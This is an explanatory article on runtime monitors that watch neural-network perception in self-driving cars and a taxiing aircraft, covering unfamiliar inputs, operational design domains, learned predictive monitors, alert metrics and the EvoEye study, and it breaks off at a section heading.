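# Runtime monitors for neural networks in self-driving cars: detecting unfamiliar inputs and warning before hazards

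## What a runtime monitor does in a self-driving car

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside a neural network during driving and decides whether to raise an alert, a signal that the car should stop relying on the network now or in the near future. Self-driving cars use neural networks to turn camera images into facts about the road. These networks learn their behaviour from examples, so no complete specification of it exists. Tests before release cover only some of the situations a car can meet on the road, so some checking has to happen while the car drives. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) uses the term "runtime monitor" only for programs that observe the network from outside and leave it unmodified, so a manufacturer can add one without retraining the network.

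### A network that estimates one number

Suppose a car has a single forward camera. For each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance between the car and the line it should follow, here the middle of the lane. A controller written in ordinary code steers the car to bring this error towards zero. The engineers trained the network on dry two-lane roads between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m.

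The arrangement comes from aviation. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system whose neural network estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline. In its example of a safety requirement, the aircraft should not be more than 2.5 metres off the centreline for more than 10 time steps. A car needs a much tighter limit, because a 1.8-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side.

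Suppose the car is driving at dusk after rain. Light reflects off the asphalt in a strip beside the painted line, and the network returns an offset of 0.1 metres when the true offset is 0.7. The output gives no sign of the error, because the network applies the same fixed arithmetic to any image, even one of a brick wall, and returns a number without an error bar. The controller therefore makes only a very small correction.

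Networks that sort images into classes produce a score for each class that looks like a probability. The usual formula, softmax, turns the raw scores z into p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). With raw scores of 8 for "car", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "pedestrian", "car" gets 0.997. If we subtract 10 from all three, every raw score is negative, but "car" still gets 0.997 because the common factor cancels. The result depends only on how far apart the raw scores are, so it can be very high for an image that resembles none of the classes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists this overconfidence among the reasons why engineers cannot rely on a network's scores alone to detect its failures.

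### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data on which a network trained. An input unlike those situations is out-of-distribution (OOD). The operational design domain (ODD) is a written description of the conditions under which a driving system, or one component of it, is meant to operate safely, such as certain classes of road and rain up to a certain intensity. If the ODD permits rain at night but the training images include none, a wet road at night is out-of-distribution even though it is within the ODD.

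In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) draw the training distribution as a region inside the operational design domain (ODD), because engineers generally write the ODD first and then collect data to fit it. They acknowledge that, in principle, either region can extend beyond the other. Their test case is an aircraft finding the runway.

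Different kinds of unfamiliar input call for different remedies. Fog and dusk change how familiar things such as road markings look, which specialists call covariate shift. Other inputs contain something new, such as an animal on the road or a road layout absent from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing in front of a car whose network was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with no class for dogs, so every label the network can give the dog is wrong. For the lane-following car, the nearest equivalent is perhaps an unmarked fork, where the line to follow has no single position until somebody chooses a route. Software that removes haze from the image, or a backup sensor, may correct the estimate in fog, but neither helps with the dog or the fork.

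(The names vary. Ferreira and colleagues call a new class "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known objects with strange attributes or in strange positions, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats for a detector trained in summer. Dario and colleagues put all of these under semantic shift.)

### Unfamiliar, wrong, unsafe

Engineers can build a monitor to answer any of three questions. Is this input unfamiliar? Is this output wrong? Is the car about to become unsafe? The answers often coincide, which makes it easy to treat the questions as one. Some invented situations for the lane-following car pull them apart:

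| Situation | Unfamiliar input? | Wrong output? | Car about to become unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd new billboard stands beside a road that the car follows well | Yes | No | No |
| A tar seam on a familiar road throws one estimate off by a metre, and the next image corrects it | No | Yes | No |
| The car enters a familiar bend too fast, with a correct estimate | No | No | Yes |
| Rain at night hides the markings and the car drifts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

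A monitor that compares images with the training data correctly flags an unfamiliar billboard, but the billboard is not a hazard, so a car that brakes in response does so unnecessarily.

Checking for unfamiliar inputs is practical because the builder needs only the training data, with no examples of failure. Nobody labels the road as the car drives, so a monitor cannot compare the network's output with the correct answer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review that covers far more than cars, describes how operators use changes in the data as a proxy for performance they cannot measure.

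Calling an output wrong requires a threshold. An estimate of cross-track error is always slightly off, so someone has to decide whether an error of 5 centimetres or 50 counts as a failure. Dario and colleagues call the inputs on which a particular model is not acceptably accurate "out-of-model-scope". These inputs can lie within the training distribution, and a model may be accurate enough on some inputs outside it. Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs, and much of the support for this position comes from experiments on recorded images.

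A perception network that mistakes a tree for a street lamp does not change how the car drives, but one that misses a pedestrian may kill someone. Whether an error matters can also depend on the car's speed and distance. To predict danger, a monitor's builder therefore needs a requirement on the whole vehicle, such as the limit on cross-track error, and a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead of a failure the monitor should warn. Torfah and colleagues want a monitor of this kind for TaxiNet, and later work formally defines the ODD by whether the system will meet its requirement over the horizon.

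### Where a monitor attaches

A monitor can take its data from the network's input, inner layers, or output, or from the vehicle as a whole. This choice limits which failures the monitor can catch.

A monitor that checks the input images can use simple statistics to detect water drops on the lens or unusual lighting. A more elaborate method uses an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds an image poorly if it differs from the training data, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alert. This kind of monitor doesn't need access to the monitored network, which suits a manufacturer who bought the network from a supplier. But it also has no information about which parts of the image that network uses, so an unfamiliar billboard increases the reconstruction error whether or not it affects the steering.

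An input monitor can also work without camera images. Torfah and colleagues use semantic features, which are quantities with a plain meaning, such as rainfall, time of day or the vehicle's heading. They suggest that a monitor for TaxiNet might work better without the camera images or the network's output, because a check should use data more reliable than the thing it checks. Such a monitor only works if the car can measure the features while driving, and a simulator supplies many quantities that a real car cannot measure.

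A monitor can compare the values of neurons inside the network with their values during training. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2019 design that records the range of each neuron in a hidden layer. If a neuron stayed between 0 and 4.1 on all the training images and a new image drives it to 6.3, the monitor raises an alert. Checking these ranges takes little computation, but it can miss unfamiliar inputs, because two neurons can each stay within range in a combination that never occurred in training. The builder must also choose which layer to monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on that choice.

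Basic physics can catch many errors in the network's output. If the camera delivers 20 images a second and the estimate jumps from 0.1 to 1.4 metres between two of them, the implied sideways speed is 26 metres per second, which a few lines of code can reject. This check misses the reflected strip at dusk, because the strip's position hardly changes from one image to the next and the wrong estimate stays smooth. Comparison with a second camera or a laser scanner might expose the error. Other output monitors run the network several times with parts of it randomly switched off and measure how much the results vary. Schotschneider and colleagues classify this method as output monitoring, whereas Ferreira and colleagues treat it as internal to the model, so the boundaries between these categories are not firm.

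Monitors of the whole vehicle use its speed, position and planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes hazard monitors that compare a planned trajectory with the predicted motion of surrounding road users and hand control to another controller if the two conflict. The paper's own monitor is for a newer type of driving model that generates both a trajectory and a written description of the intended manoeuvre. The monitor checks whether the two match. A plan would fail this check if the description included a stop but the trajectory continued at speed. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the description and trajectory can contain the same mistake about the road.

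### From alert to fallback

An alert protects people only if the car acts on it. The car's response, called the fallback, is to brake, switch to a simpler controller or hand over to a human. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, tie the choice to the level of automation. At Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, an alert can start a handover. At Level 4, where the car has to reach safety by itself, it can start a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car can also respond more mildly. Keser, Shoeb and Schwalbe, in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), describe monitors that pass a measure of uncertainty to later components, and a path planner could use that to keep wider margins.

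None of the drastic options is safe everywhere. A driver who has been reading for twenty minutes cannot take over the steering in a bend with one second's warning, and emergency braking on a motorway risks a collision from behind. A simpler controller would still need to know where the lane is, and in the running example only the network provided that information.

The fallback also determines how early the alert must come. A car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. Half a second of delay before the brakes act adds another 10 metres. So if the network is going to fail at a bend, the alert must come at least 50 metres before it, or 2.5 seconds at the original speed. Torfah and colleagues therefore base the prediction horizon on how long the contingency plan takes.

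Planning can preserve a fallback that would otherwise be lost. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (MPC is model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next stretch of motion), a simulated drone has to cross a road. Its fallback is to crash-land on either side of the road, never on it. The planner slows and lowers the drone before the crossing so that it can still land off the road if an alert comes late. Similarly, a car that slows before a junction with poor visibility is more likely to have a fallback available after a late alert.

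### Measuring a monitor

Most monitors base each decision on an observation window, the most recent time steps of data. Suppose a test yields 1,000 such windows, and a failure follows 50 of them within the prediction horizon. The monitor raises an alert in 40 of those 50 windows and in 95 of the other 950.

The monitor's detection rate, the share of failures for which it gave an alert, is 40/50, or 80%. The remaining 10 failures are missed hazards. Its false-alert rate, the share of safe windows in which it raised an alert, is 95/950, or 10%. At that rate, a monitor that decides once a second would produce about 360 false alerts in an hour of safe driving. Of the 135 alerts it raised, 95 are false, about 70%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because the monitor is right in 89.5% of windows, while a program that never raises an alert would be right in 95%.

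These counts depend on the horizon. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) classes an alert as false if no violation of the safety requirement occurs a set number of steps later, so a warning that comes much too early can count as an error. In closed-loop tests, the network's outputs steer the vehicle and so shape its next inputs. If the fallback brakes the car, the test no longer shows whether the car would have left its lane. Cluitmans therefore also records how many runs contain an alert and how many end in a violation. In a simulator, testers can replay the same drive with the monitor switched off to see what would have happened.

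Lead time is the interval between the alert and the failure. If the alert comes at 12.0 seconds and the car would reach the point of failure, a bend, at 13.5 seconds, the lead time is 1.5 seconds, or 30 metres at 20 metres per second. After the half-second delay, 20 metres remain for braking. The car still reaches the bend at about 14 metres per second (51 km/h), but someone who counts detections without considering their timing would count this alert as a success.

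Many monitors compute a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alerts. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen window before a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. For example, if three windows before failures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four safe windows score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure window scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC does not reflect how rare failures are or how early the alerts come. A car also has to run at one threshold, usually one with very few false alerts, and two monitors with equal AUROC can behave quite differently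 there.

All these figures also depend on which of the three questions the labels are based on. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alerts, all on unfamiliar images, and in 70 cases the car would have held its lane without help. The monitor has no false alerts if the labels mark unfamiliar images, but 70 if they mark failures.

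## Monitors trained in simulation to warn before junctions and sharp turns

A monitor that warns of danger must be trained on examples of danger, which are safer to collect in a simulator, where a car can leave its lane repeatedly without hurting anyone, than on public roads. The simulator also records the true cross-track error at every step, so a program can later identify the moments shortly before a failure. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, present a framework for learning monitors from system behaviour. It treats the monitored network as a black box, so the monitor's builder does not need to examine the network's internals.

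Junctions and sharp turns seem well suited to this kind of monitor. In a sharp turn, much of the lane lies outside a forward camera's view, and at a junction the painted line may stop, so a network that estimates cross-track error gets poor input in both places. But a map shows junctions and turns long before the camera can. A monitor given the distance to the next junction, or the curvature of the road ahead, could raise an alert while the network's estimates are still good.

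### The operational design domain as a set of observations

In the framework, a situation belongs to the ODD if the system will keep meeting its safety requirement for some time to come, whereas the ODD in the previous section was a written document. Cluitmans, who applied a variation of the framework to simulated cars, restates the definition as a triple, D = (Σ_obs, obs, d).

Σ_obs is the set of things the monitor can observe at one time step, such as a speed, a rainfall level and a distance to the next turn. The mapping obs takes a system trace τ, which is a full record of what the system and its surroundings did, and returns the sequence of observations σ that the monitor would have received. For example, τ may include the exact position of every vehicle even if σ does not. The number d is the prediction horizon in time steps.

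The triple then picks out a set of observation sequences:

⟦D⟧ = { σ : for every system trace τ with obs(τ) = σ, and every continuation τ′ of d steps, τ followed by τ′ satisfies φ }

Here φ is the safety requirement, such as a limit on cross-track error. An observation sequence is inside the ODD only if every situation that could have produced it stays safe for d more steps. If a road with fresh paint and a road with worn paint produce the same observations, and the car leaves its lane only on the worn one, those observations are outside the ODD.

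The formula is useful when read as covering only continuations that the system can produce. Read literally, it covers every conceivable continuation, including ones in which the car jumps sideways by ten metres, and almost nothing would be inside the ODD. Observations that no system trace ever produces also count as inside, because no trace exists that could violate the condition. This is harmless in theory, but it matters when a simulator stands in for the real system. A real road can produce observations that the simulator never did, and the simulated runs then contain no reason for an alert.

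A monitor is a function f that maps each observation window of fixed length l to 0 or 1. An output of 1 means "inside the ODD", and 0 is the alert. A perfect monitor would return 1 exactly for the sequences in ⟦D⟧. Nobody can list that set for a real driving system, so the builder estimates it from examples.

### Drawing scenarios and running them

The examples begin with a description of the situations to simulate, which an engineer writes as a probability distribution in the programming language Scenic. Torfah and colleagues give a short Scenic program for TaxiNet, the taxiing aircraft of the previous section. The program draws a time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., places the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, and turns it by up to 30 degrees. Rain falls in a third of the draws, and only with certain types of cloud.

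For the lane-following car, a similar program might randomly choose the radius of the next bend, the car's speed, the condition of the lane markings and the time of day. The probability of each choice matters because the monitor can learn only from the situations the program generates. If the program chooses a sharp turn in 1% of runs, 500 runs will contain about five sharp turns.

VerifAI, an open-source toolkit, draws scenes from the Scenic program and sends each one to a simulator for a closed-loop run. It checks each run against the safety requirement and can give it a score as well as a pass or fail. For a rule that cross-track error e must stay below 0.85 metres, the score is the smallest value of 0.85 − |e| during the run. A run whose largest error was 0.3 metres scores 0.55, one that reached 0.8 metres scores 0.05, and one that reached 1.2 metres scores −0.35.

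The toolkit can spread its tests evenly over the possible scenes, or it can use the scores from past runs to concentrate on scenes likely to produce a failure. In the second mode, a search could move from the run that scored 0.05 to slightly faster or tighter versions of the same bend. This yields many more failures per hour of simulation, but it also overrepresents failures in the data, so a classifier trained on these runs without correction may greatly overestimate the danger of sharp turns.

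Next comes a program called a mapper, which plays the part of obs. It strips each run down to quantities that the vehicle could measure reliably for itself. It can also compute new ones from the recent past, such as how fast the heading has been changing. (Which quantities to keep turns out to matter a great deal, and the next section takes that up.)

### One run, cut into labelled windows

The procedure slides a window of fixed length along each run and treats every position as a separate training example, because a monitor trained on whole runs from their first step might depend on how runs happen to begin or on events long past.

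Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and the simulator takes a step every quarter of a second, so the car covers 5 metres per step. A sharp turn begins at step 36. The network's estimates get worse in the turn, and at step 40 the cross-track error passes the 0.85-metre limit. Each window is 5 steps long, and the program labels it unsafe if the violation falls within the horizon d, the 10 steps after the window ends.

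| Steps in the window | Steps checked for a violation | Distance to the turn at the end | Cross-track error at the end | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 21–30 | 80 m | 0.10 m | Safe |
| 25–29 | 30–39 | 35 m | 0.10 m | Safe |
| 26–30 | 31–40 | 30 m | 0.10 m | Unsafe |
| 31–35 | 36–45 | 5 m | 0.15 m | Unsafe |
| 35–39 | 40–49 | In the turn | 0.70 m | Unsafe |

If the steps are numbered from 1, the run yields 35 windows that end before the violation. The 25 windows ending at steps 5 to 29 are safe, and the 10 ending at steps 30 to 39 are unsafe. The program discards later windows because the violation has already happened by then.

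The windows ending at steps 29 and 30 are almost identical but have opposite labels. No classifier will put the boundary in exactly the right place, and a mistake of one step there does little harm. It matters more that the cross-track error remains ordinary in the first six unsafe windows. Only the distance to the turn distinguishes them from windows on a straight road. A monitor that received only the cross-track error could not warn until the car was already drifting.

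The labels also don't distinguish alerts that leave enough room to stop from alerts that come too late. With the braking figures from the previous section, the car needs 50 metres to stop, which is 10 steps at this speed. An alert at step 30 is therefore just in time, and an alert at step 35 leaves only half the necessary distance, but the classifier is scored the same for both. An engineer who wants a margin has to choose a horizon longer than the stopping time. With d = 14, the windows are labelled unsafe from step 26, but the monitor must then predict further ahead, which is harder.

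Torfah and colleagues used a more lenient labelling rule for TaxiNet. Their program skips the 5 steps after the window, checks the next 10, and labels the window safe if the requirement holds in at least 8 of them. A single bad step, like the one at the tar seam in the previous section, no longer makes a window unsafe. If the lane-following car stays outside its limit from step 40 onwards, this rule labels windows unsafe if they end at step 27 or later. For the window ending at step 27, the program checks steps 33 to 42, which include three violations.

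### Training, and retraining on mistakes

Any method that sorts examples into two classes can learn a monitor from these windows. Torfah and colleagues accepted a monitor with some errors because simulated data contain noise and the number of possible observations grows quickly. For TaxiNet, even a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels, 8 starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks gives 6,144 combinations at a single time step. When identical windows have different outcomes, no monitor can reproduce every label.

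The researchers chose a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as "is it later than noon?" and "is the sky clear?". Each path through the questions ends in a decision to give an alert or not. An engineer can read the tree and object to it, which is harder with a neural network. The researchers also weighted the errors during training so that the monitor would miss fewer dangerous situations but give more false alerts. Suppose 60 safe windows and 8 unsafe ones reach the same end point of the tree. A simple majority would give no alert, but if each unsafe window counts ten times, the vote is 80 to 60 in favor of an alert.

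The training data came from 500 simulated runs. The first monitor received only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading, with a window of a single step. It raised most of its alerts between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather. This matched the researchers' observation that on clear afternoons the aircraft's own shadow fell into the picture and the network's estimates went wrong. In most of those simulations, the aircraft left the runway. In heavy cloud there was no shadow, and alerts were much rarer. The monitor had therefore found a real weakness of the network without using any camera images, but it worked more like a rule for when to use the network than a warning of a particular hazard ahead. A second monitor, with ten-step windows and data on skid marks, reacted to a particular stretch of runway.

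A first monitor will make mistakes, which the builder can find in simulation. The builder runs new scenarios with and without the monitor and collects the false alerts and missed hazards as counterexamples. The builder then adds these to the training data, trains again and repeats the search. In 2021 Torfah and colleagues described this loop as a direction beyond ordinary learning. By 2022 Torfah and Seshia's framework centred on this loop and on conformance testing, which compares the monitor's verdicts with the system's behaviour.

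Retraining on counterexamples uses data efficiently. If a monitor errs on 2% of windows, 1,000 random windows contain about 20 mistakes, and the other 980 mostly repeat what it already gets right. But the training data can fill up with awkward cases. The error rate on the collected counterexamples is a poor guide to performance in ordinary driving, so each round needs a test on fresh scenarios drawn from the original distribution. More rounds do not guarantee a better monitor. In the more complex of Cluitmans's simulated scenes, retrained decision trees raised far too many alerts.

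Torfah and Seshia evaluated their framework on a driving case study. In the group's 2023 driving experiments, the monitored network was small, with three convolutional layers, the standard building blocks for processing images. It had learned to estimate cross-track error from 99,000 images, all taken in restricted weather and at restricted times of day. This restriction leaves a known gap in the network's training, so the experimenters can check whether the learned monitor detects it. Weaknesses that come from the shape of the road are harder to plan, because nobody knows beforehand how tight a bend the network can handle.

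### Forecasting the safety measure, or the system

Labelling windows only "safe" or "unsafe" loses information, because a window before a run that peaks at 0.84 metres from the middle of the lane gets the same label as one before a run that never leaves the middle. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), one of several attempts to do better, forecasts a safety measure over time. It starts from the observation that a component's effect on safety depends on the system and surroundings in which it operates, so a monitor has to follow the surroundings as well as the component's outputs.

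For the lane-following car, such a monitor might forecast cross-track errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 metres at four points ahead. The car can then estimate when it will exceed the 0.85-metre limit and by how much. An engineer could tighten the limit to 0.6 metres without relabelling the windows.

A monitor that forecasts the average error can miss rare failures. Suppose that of ten similar approaches to a bend, nine end with an error of 0.1 metres and one with an error of 1.5 metres. The average is 0.24 metres, which is well within the limit, so the monitor raises no alert even though one approach in ten ends off the lane. To catch such failures, it would have to forecast the range of outcomes, or at least the worst ones.

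Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, take a different route. They first learn a model of how the system moves from state to state, and the monitor then computes the risk from that model. In a hidden Markov model, each state leads to other states with certain probabilities, and the monitor receives only noisy observations of where the system is. Their version stores a range for each probability instead of a single number, and the range narrows as evidence comes in. While new data agree with the existing range, each end of it moves by the rule

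new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

where N is the number of new visits to a state, k is how many of them led to the next state in question, and n is the weight given to earlier evidence. Take a starting range of 0.01 to 0.99 with n = 10. If the system visits a state 4 times and goes on to a dangerous one once, the range becomes about 0.08 to 0.78. After 100 visits with 25 dangerous continuations, it would be 0.23 to 0.32. An ordinary model that simply counts would store 0.25 in both cases.

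The monitor computes the highest risk that the ranges allow, so its estimates are cautious where data are scarce. The procedure then runs more simulations around observation sequences for which the highest and lowest possible risk are far apart. In a test with two robots, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the model with ranges almost always overestimated it. Choosing where to sample let the procedure reach the same quality after exploring about two thirds as many states in one test, but it made little difference in an aircraft-landing test.

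Skurka and colleagues also compared their monitors with two that learn directly from data, as the decision tree for TaxiNet did. Theirs were clearly more accurate on the same amount of data, but one of the other two was designed for systems without randomness, so the comparison was not quite fair. The tests covered a landing aircraft, two robots and the board game snakes and ladders, but no cars. The method needs a list of states and possible transitions in advance, and when the researchers withheld part of the state in the board game, the monitor underestimated some risks. The method did not finish within 12 hours on the largest landing model, which had 21,520 states, and a junction with five other vehicles would probably need many more.

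### EvoEye at a junction and on a highway

The most detailed recent results for cars come from Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*. Their monitor runs beside Apollo, a complete driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the driving simulator CARLA. It reads the messages that pass between Apollo's parts rather than monitoring a single network. These messages contain the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path, and the control commands. A small neural network uses the last 5 frames (a quarter of a second at 20 frames per second) to compute the risk of a collision within 3 seconds.

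As in the worked run, a frame is labeled unsafe if a collision occurs within the next 3 seconds (0 < t_collision − t ≤ 3 seconds). The researchers built two families of scenarios. In one, six other vehicles cut in and brake on a highway, with 20 adjustable quantities such as speeds and trigger points. In the other, Apollo drives through a four-way junction while five vehicles turn, cross and merge around it, with 10 adjustable quantities. The researchers collected 12 hours of random runs for each family, used the first 6 hours for training, and split the rest between setting thresholds and testing.

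They set the thresholds for a false-alert rate of 5% or 1% per frame. At the 5% setting, the monitor flagged 65% of the unsafe frames at the junction and 49% on the highway. The best of the simpler monitors flagged 35% and 11%. The simpler monitors included time-to-collision, which divides the gap to another vehicle by the closing speed, and an autoencoder trained on collision-free frames. The autoencoder did poorly even though it received the same messages, so the unusual messages were evidently not the same as the dangerous ones.

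A driver would experience whole journeys, not single frames, and there the picture is less flattering. The published precision and detection rates allow one to work out how many test runs contained at least one alert:

| Scenario | False-alert target per frame | Collision runs with an alert | Collision-free runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway | 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
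| Junction | 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction | 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

At the 5% setting, the monitor raised an alert in nearly every run, whether or not the run ended in a collision. Cheng and colleagues report an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 87.9% for the junction. A program that raised an alert in every run would score 85.7%, because three quarters of the test runs ended in a collision. The stricter setting separates the two kinds of run much better at the junction, but it misses 35 of the 99 collisions. If an alert counted only after the monitor stayed above its threshold for three frames in a row, the 5% setting would flag 91 of the 99 collision runs and 18 of the 33 others.

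Collisions are much rarer on real roads than in the test. If one junction crossing in 10,000 ended in a collision, and the monitor raised an alert in 4 of every 33 safe crossings, as in the test, there would be about 1,200 false alerts for each collision, detected or not. The real number should be lower, because the safe runs in the test came from deliberately crowded scenes and an ordinary crossing should trigger fewer alerts. Even so, the proportion of correct alerts in the test cannot be applied to real traffic.

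The median lead time at the junction was 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for time-to-collision. The braking car in the previous section could stop in time with the longer warning but not with the shorter one. On the highway, the median was 4.2 seconds. Cheng and colleagues count this as timely, but it is longer than the 3-second horizon, so at least half of the first alerts on the highway came in frames labelled safe. Some of these alerts may have correctly anticipated the collision, but others were probably false alerts that a collision happened to follow, since there were also alerts in 42 of 50 collision-free runs. The researchers did not connect the alerts to the brakes, so the tests do not show how many collisions the warnings would have prevented.

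### Choosing new scenarios by the monitor's errors

EvoEye also has its own version of retraining on counterexamples. After each simulated run, it computes the average gap between the monitor's risk score and the correct label, which is 1 for unsafe frames and 0 for safe ones. If a run has 60 unsafe frames scored 0.2 and 140 safe frames scored 0.05, the average gap is (60 × 0.8 + 140 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.275. If the monitor had scored the unsafe frames 0.9, the gap would be 0.065.

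To create a new scenario, the program picks an earlier one at random and finds its neighbours, the past scenarios whose settings each differ from its own by no more than 20% of that quantity's range. If the monitor's errors on these neighbours are large on average, or vary a lot, the program is likely to draw the new scenario from the same neighbourhood. Otherwise it draws from the whole range. After every 20 new runs it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors, because the new version may do well on scenarios where the old one had large errors.

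Six more hours of simulation raised the proportion of unsafe frames detected at the 5% setting from 65% to 75% at the junction and from 49% to 56% on the highway. At the 1% setting, the junction figure rose from 25% to 48%. Much of this improvement might have come from having more data of any kind, so it should be compared with the effect of six hours of random scenarios. At the junction, random scenarios also raised detection, to 70% at the 5% setting and 42% at the 1% setting. On the highway, they lowered it to 43% and 15%. A search for scenarios that cause collisions did no better than random choice at the junction, perhaps because the monitor already recognised many of the collisions found.

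At the 5% setting, the retrained monitor caught 48% of the frames that the original monitor had missed at the junction and 31% of those it had missed on the highway, compared with 39% and 14% after retraining on random scenarios. Retraining the autoencoder in the same way barely changed its results, so the benefit of new scenarios depends on the monitor. All the test scenarios came from the same two families as the training scenarios. A roundabout or a different driving system could have weaknesses that a search within those families would miss.

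### When the driving network changes

All these procedures improve the monitor but leave the driving network unchanged. A manufacturer will normally want to retrain the network too, which can make the monitor less effective. For example, after researchers retrained TaxiNet on images from clear afternoons, the shadow no longer disturbed it. A monitor trained on the old version would keep raising alerts every clear afternoon, though they would no longer be needed.

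The detection rate can fall too. Suppose a network fails 100 times in a large set of simulated drives, and the monitor gives timely alerts for 80 of the failures. Retraining removes 70 of those 80, because the network's engineers and the monitor's builder both worked on the obvious cases, and 5 of the 20 that the monitor missed. The monitor now catches 10 of the 25 remaining failures, so its detection rate has dropped from 80% to 40%, although the car is safer, with 15 missed hazards instead of 20. If retraining also introduced 10 new failures that the monitor cannot detect, the monitor would miss 25 hazards, more than at the start, even though the network would fail much less often.

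A detection rate applies only to the versions of the network and monitor that were tested. After updating the network, engineers can use the same Scenic program to generate the same scenarios again, but they cannot reuse the old runs or labels because both depend on how the old network drove.

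## Feature choice and scenes a monitor cannot tell apart

A monitor trained in simulation usually receives only a few numbers at each time step. If two scenes produce the same numbers, the monitor makes the same decision in both, however different they look. Which scenes produce the same numbers depends on how the builder writes the mapper, the program that converts a recorded run into the monitor's inputs. A better learning method cannot make the monitor distinguish those scenes afterwards.

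### Projection and filtering

Torfah and colleagues split the mapper's work into two operations, projection and filtering. Projection keeps only the quantities that the vehicle can observe and measure reliably while driving. Rainfall is observable, for example, but a builder should discard it if the rain sensor stops working when covered in mud.

A monitor's features should also be relevant to the hazard. Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis on simulated cars gives headlights as an example of a feature that is easy to observe but has almost no bearing on collisions. The thesis also leaves out the cars' absolute positions because they are unrealistic inputs for a real car. A decision tree given those positions could also learn to raise an alert at one coordinate because several simulated crashes happened there, and that rule would be useless on any other road.

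Filtering computes new quantities from recent measurements. Cluitmans subtracts the previous distance to an obstacle from the current one. If the distance falls from 12.0 to 11.2 metres in 0.1 seconds, the gap is closing at 8 metres per second. This is more useful than the car's own speed, because a fast car may be heading past the obstacle. However, the simulated sensors were idealised, and with real sensors the subtraction magnifies errors. If each distance can be off by 0.1 metres, the closing speed can be off by 2 metres per second. Comparing the first and last of five measurements, 0.4 seconds apart, reduces this error to 0.5 metres per second, but the result then takes longer to reflect braking.

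Change of heading works in a similar way. If a car at 20 metres per second turns by 6 degrees in one second, it is on a curve with a radius of about 190 metres (speed divided by turning rate in radians per second). This describes only the bend the car is already in, so for a bend 50 metres ahead, the monitor needs a map or a sensor that reaches that far.

Every filter contains a model of how things move. The radius calculation, for example, assumes that the car turned steadily throughout the second. Torfah and colleagues don't require the model to be exact, though a more precise one improves the monitor. They also allow the filter to be a neural network, which would make the monitor somewhat harder to interpret than one that uses only plain features.

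### Leaving out the camera image

The camera image holds more detail about the road than any other signal, but whatever misleads the driving network may also mislead a monitor that uses the image. Suppose the network fails on 10 of 1,000 approaches to a bend. A monitor that missed a tenth of all failures, for reasons unrelated to the network's, would miss one of them on average. But if 8 of the 10 failures come from reflections on wet asphalt, and the monitor also mistakes those reflections for lane markings, it misses at least 8.

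Rainfall, the height of the sun and the distance to the bend do not change when a reflection appears. A monitor that uses these three features can learn that this network performs worse when the sun is low and the road is wet, even without data on reflections.

Image size is also a problem. A colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers, while the monitor for TaxiNet, the taxiing aircraft, learned from 500 simulated runs. With so many inputs and so few runs, some pattern of pixels will separate failures from successes by chance.

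The same TaxiNet experiments also showed a drawback of this saving. The first monitor had no data on the runway surface, and in many runs the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the white centreline. None of the monitor's inputs changed when the aircraft reached that stretch, so the monitor had no basis for an alert.

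With skid-mark data and windows of ten steps instead of one, the second monitor raised an alert after ten steps over the marks. A simple controller standing in for a human pilot then steered the aircraft back to the centre, and the network resumed control beyond the marks. The researchers changed the features and the window length together, so the result doesn't show what each contributed. The simulator also supplied the skid-mark data. On a real runway, these would have to come from a survey or a camera, perhaps the very camera that the network uses. (Features from a large pretrained image network have the same dependence on the camera.)

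### Working back from the accident

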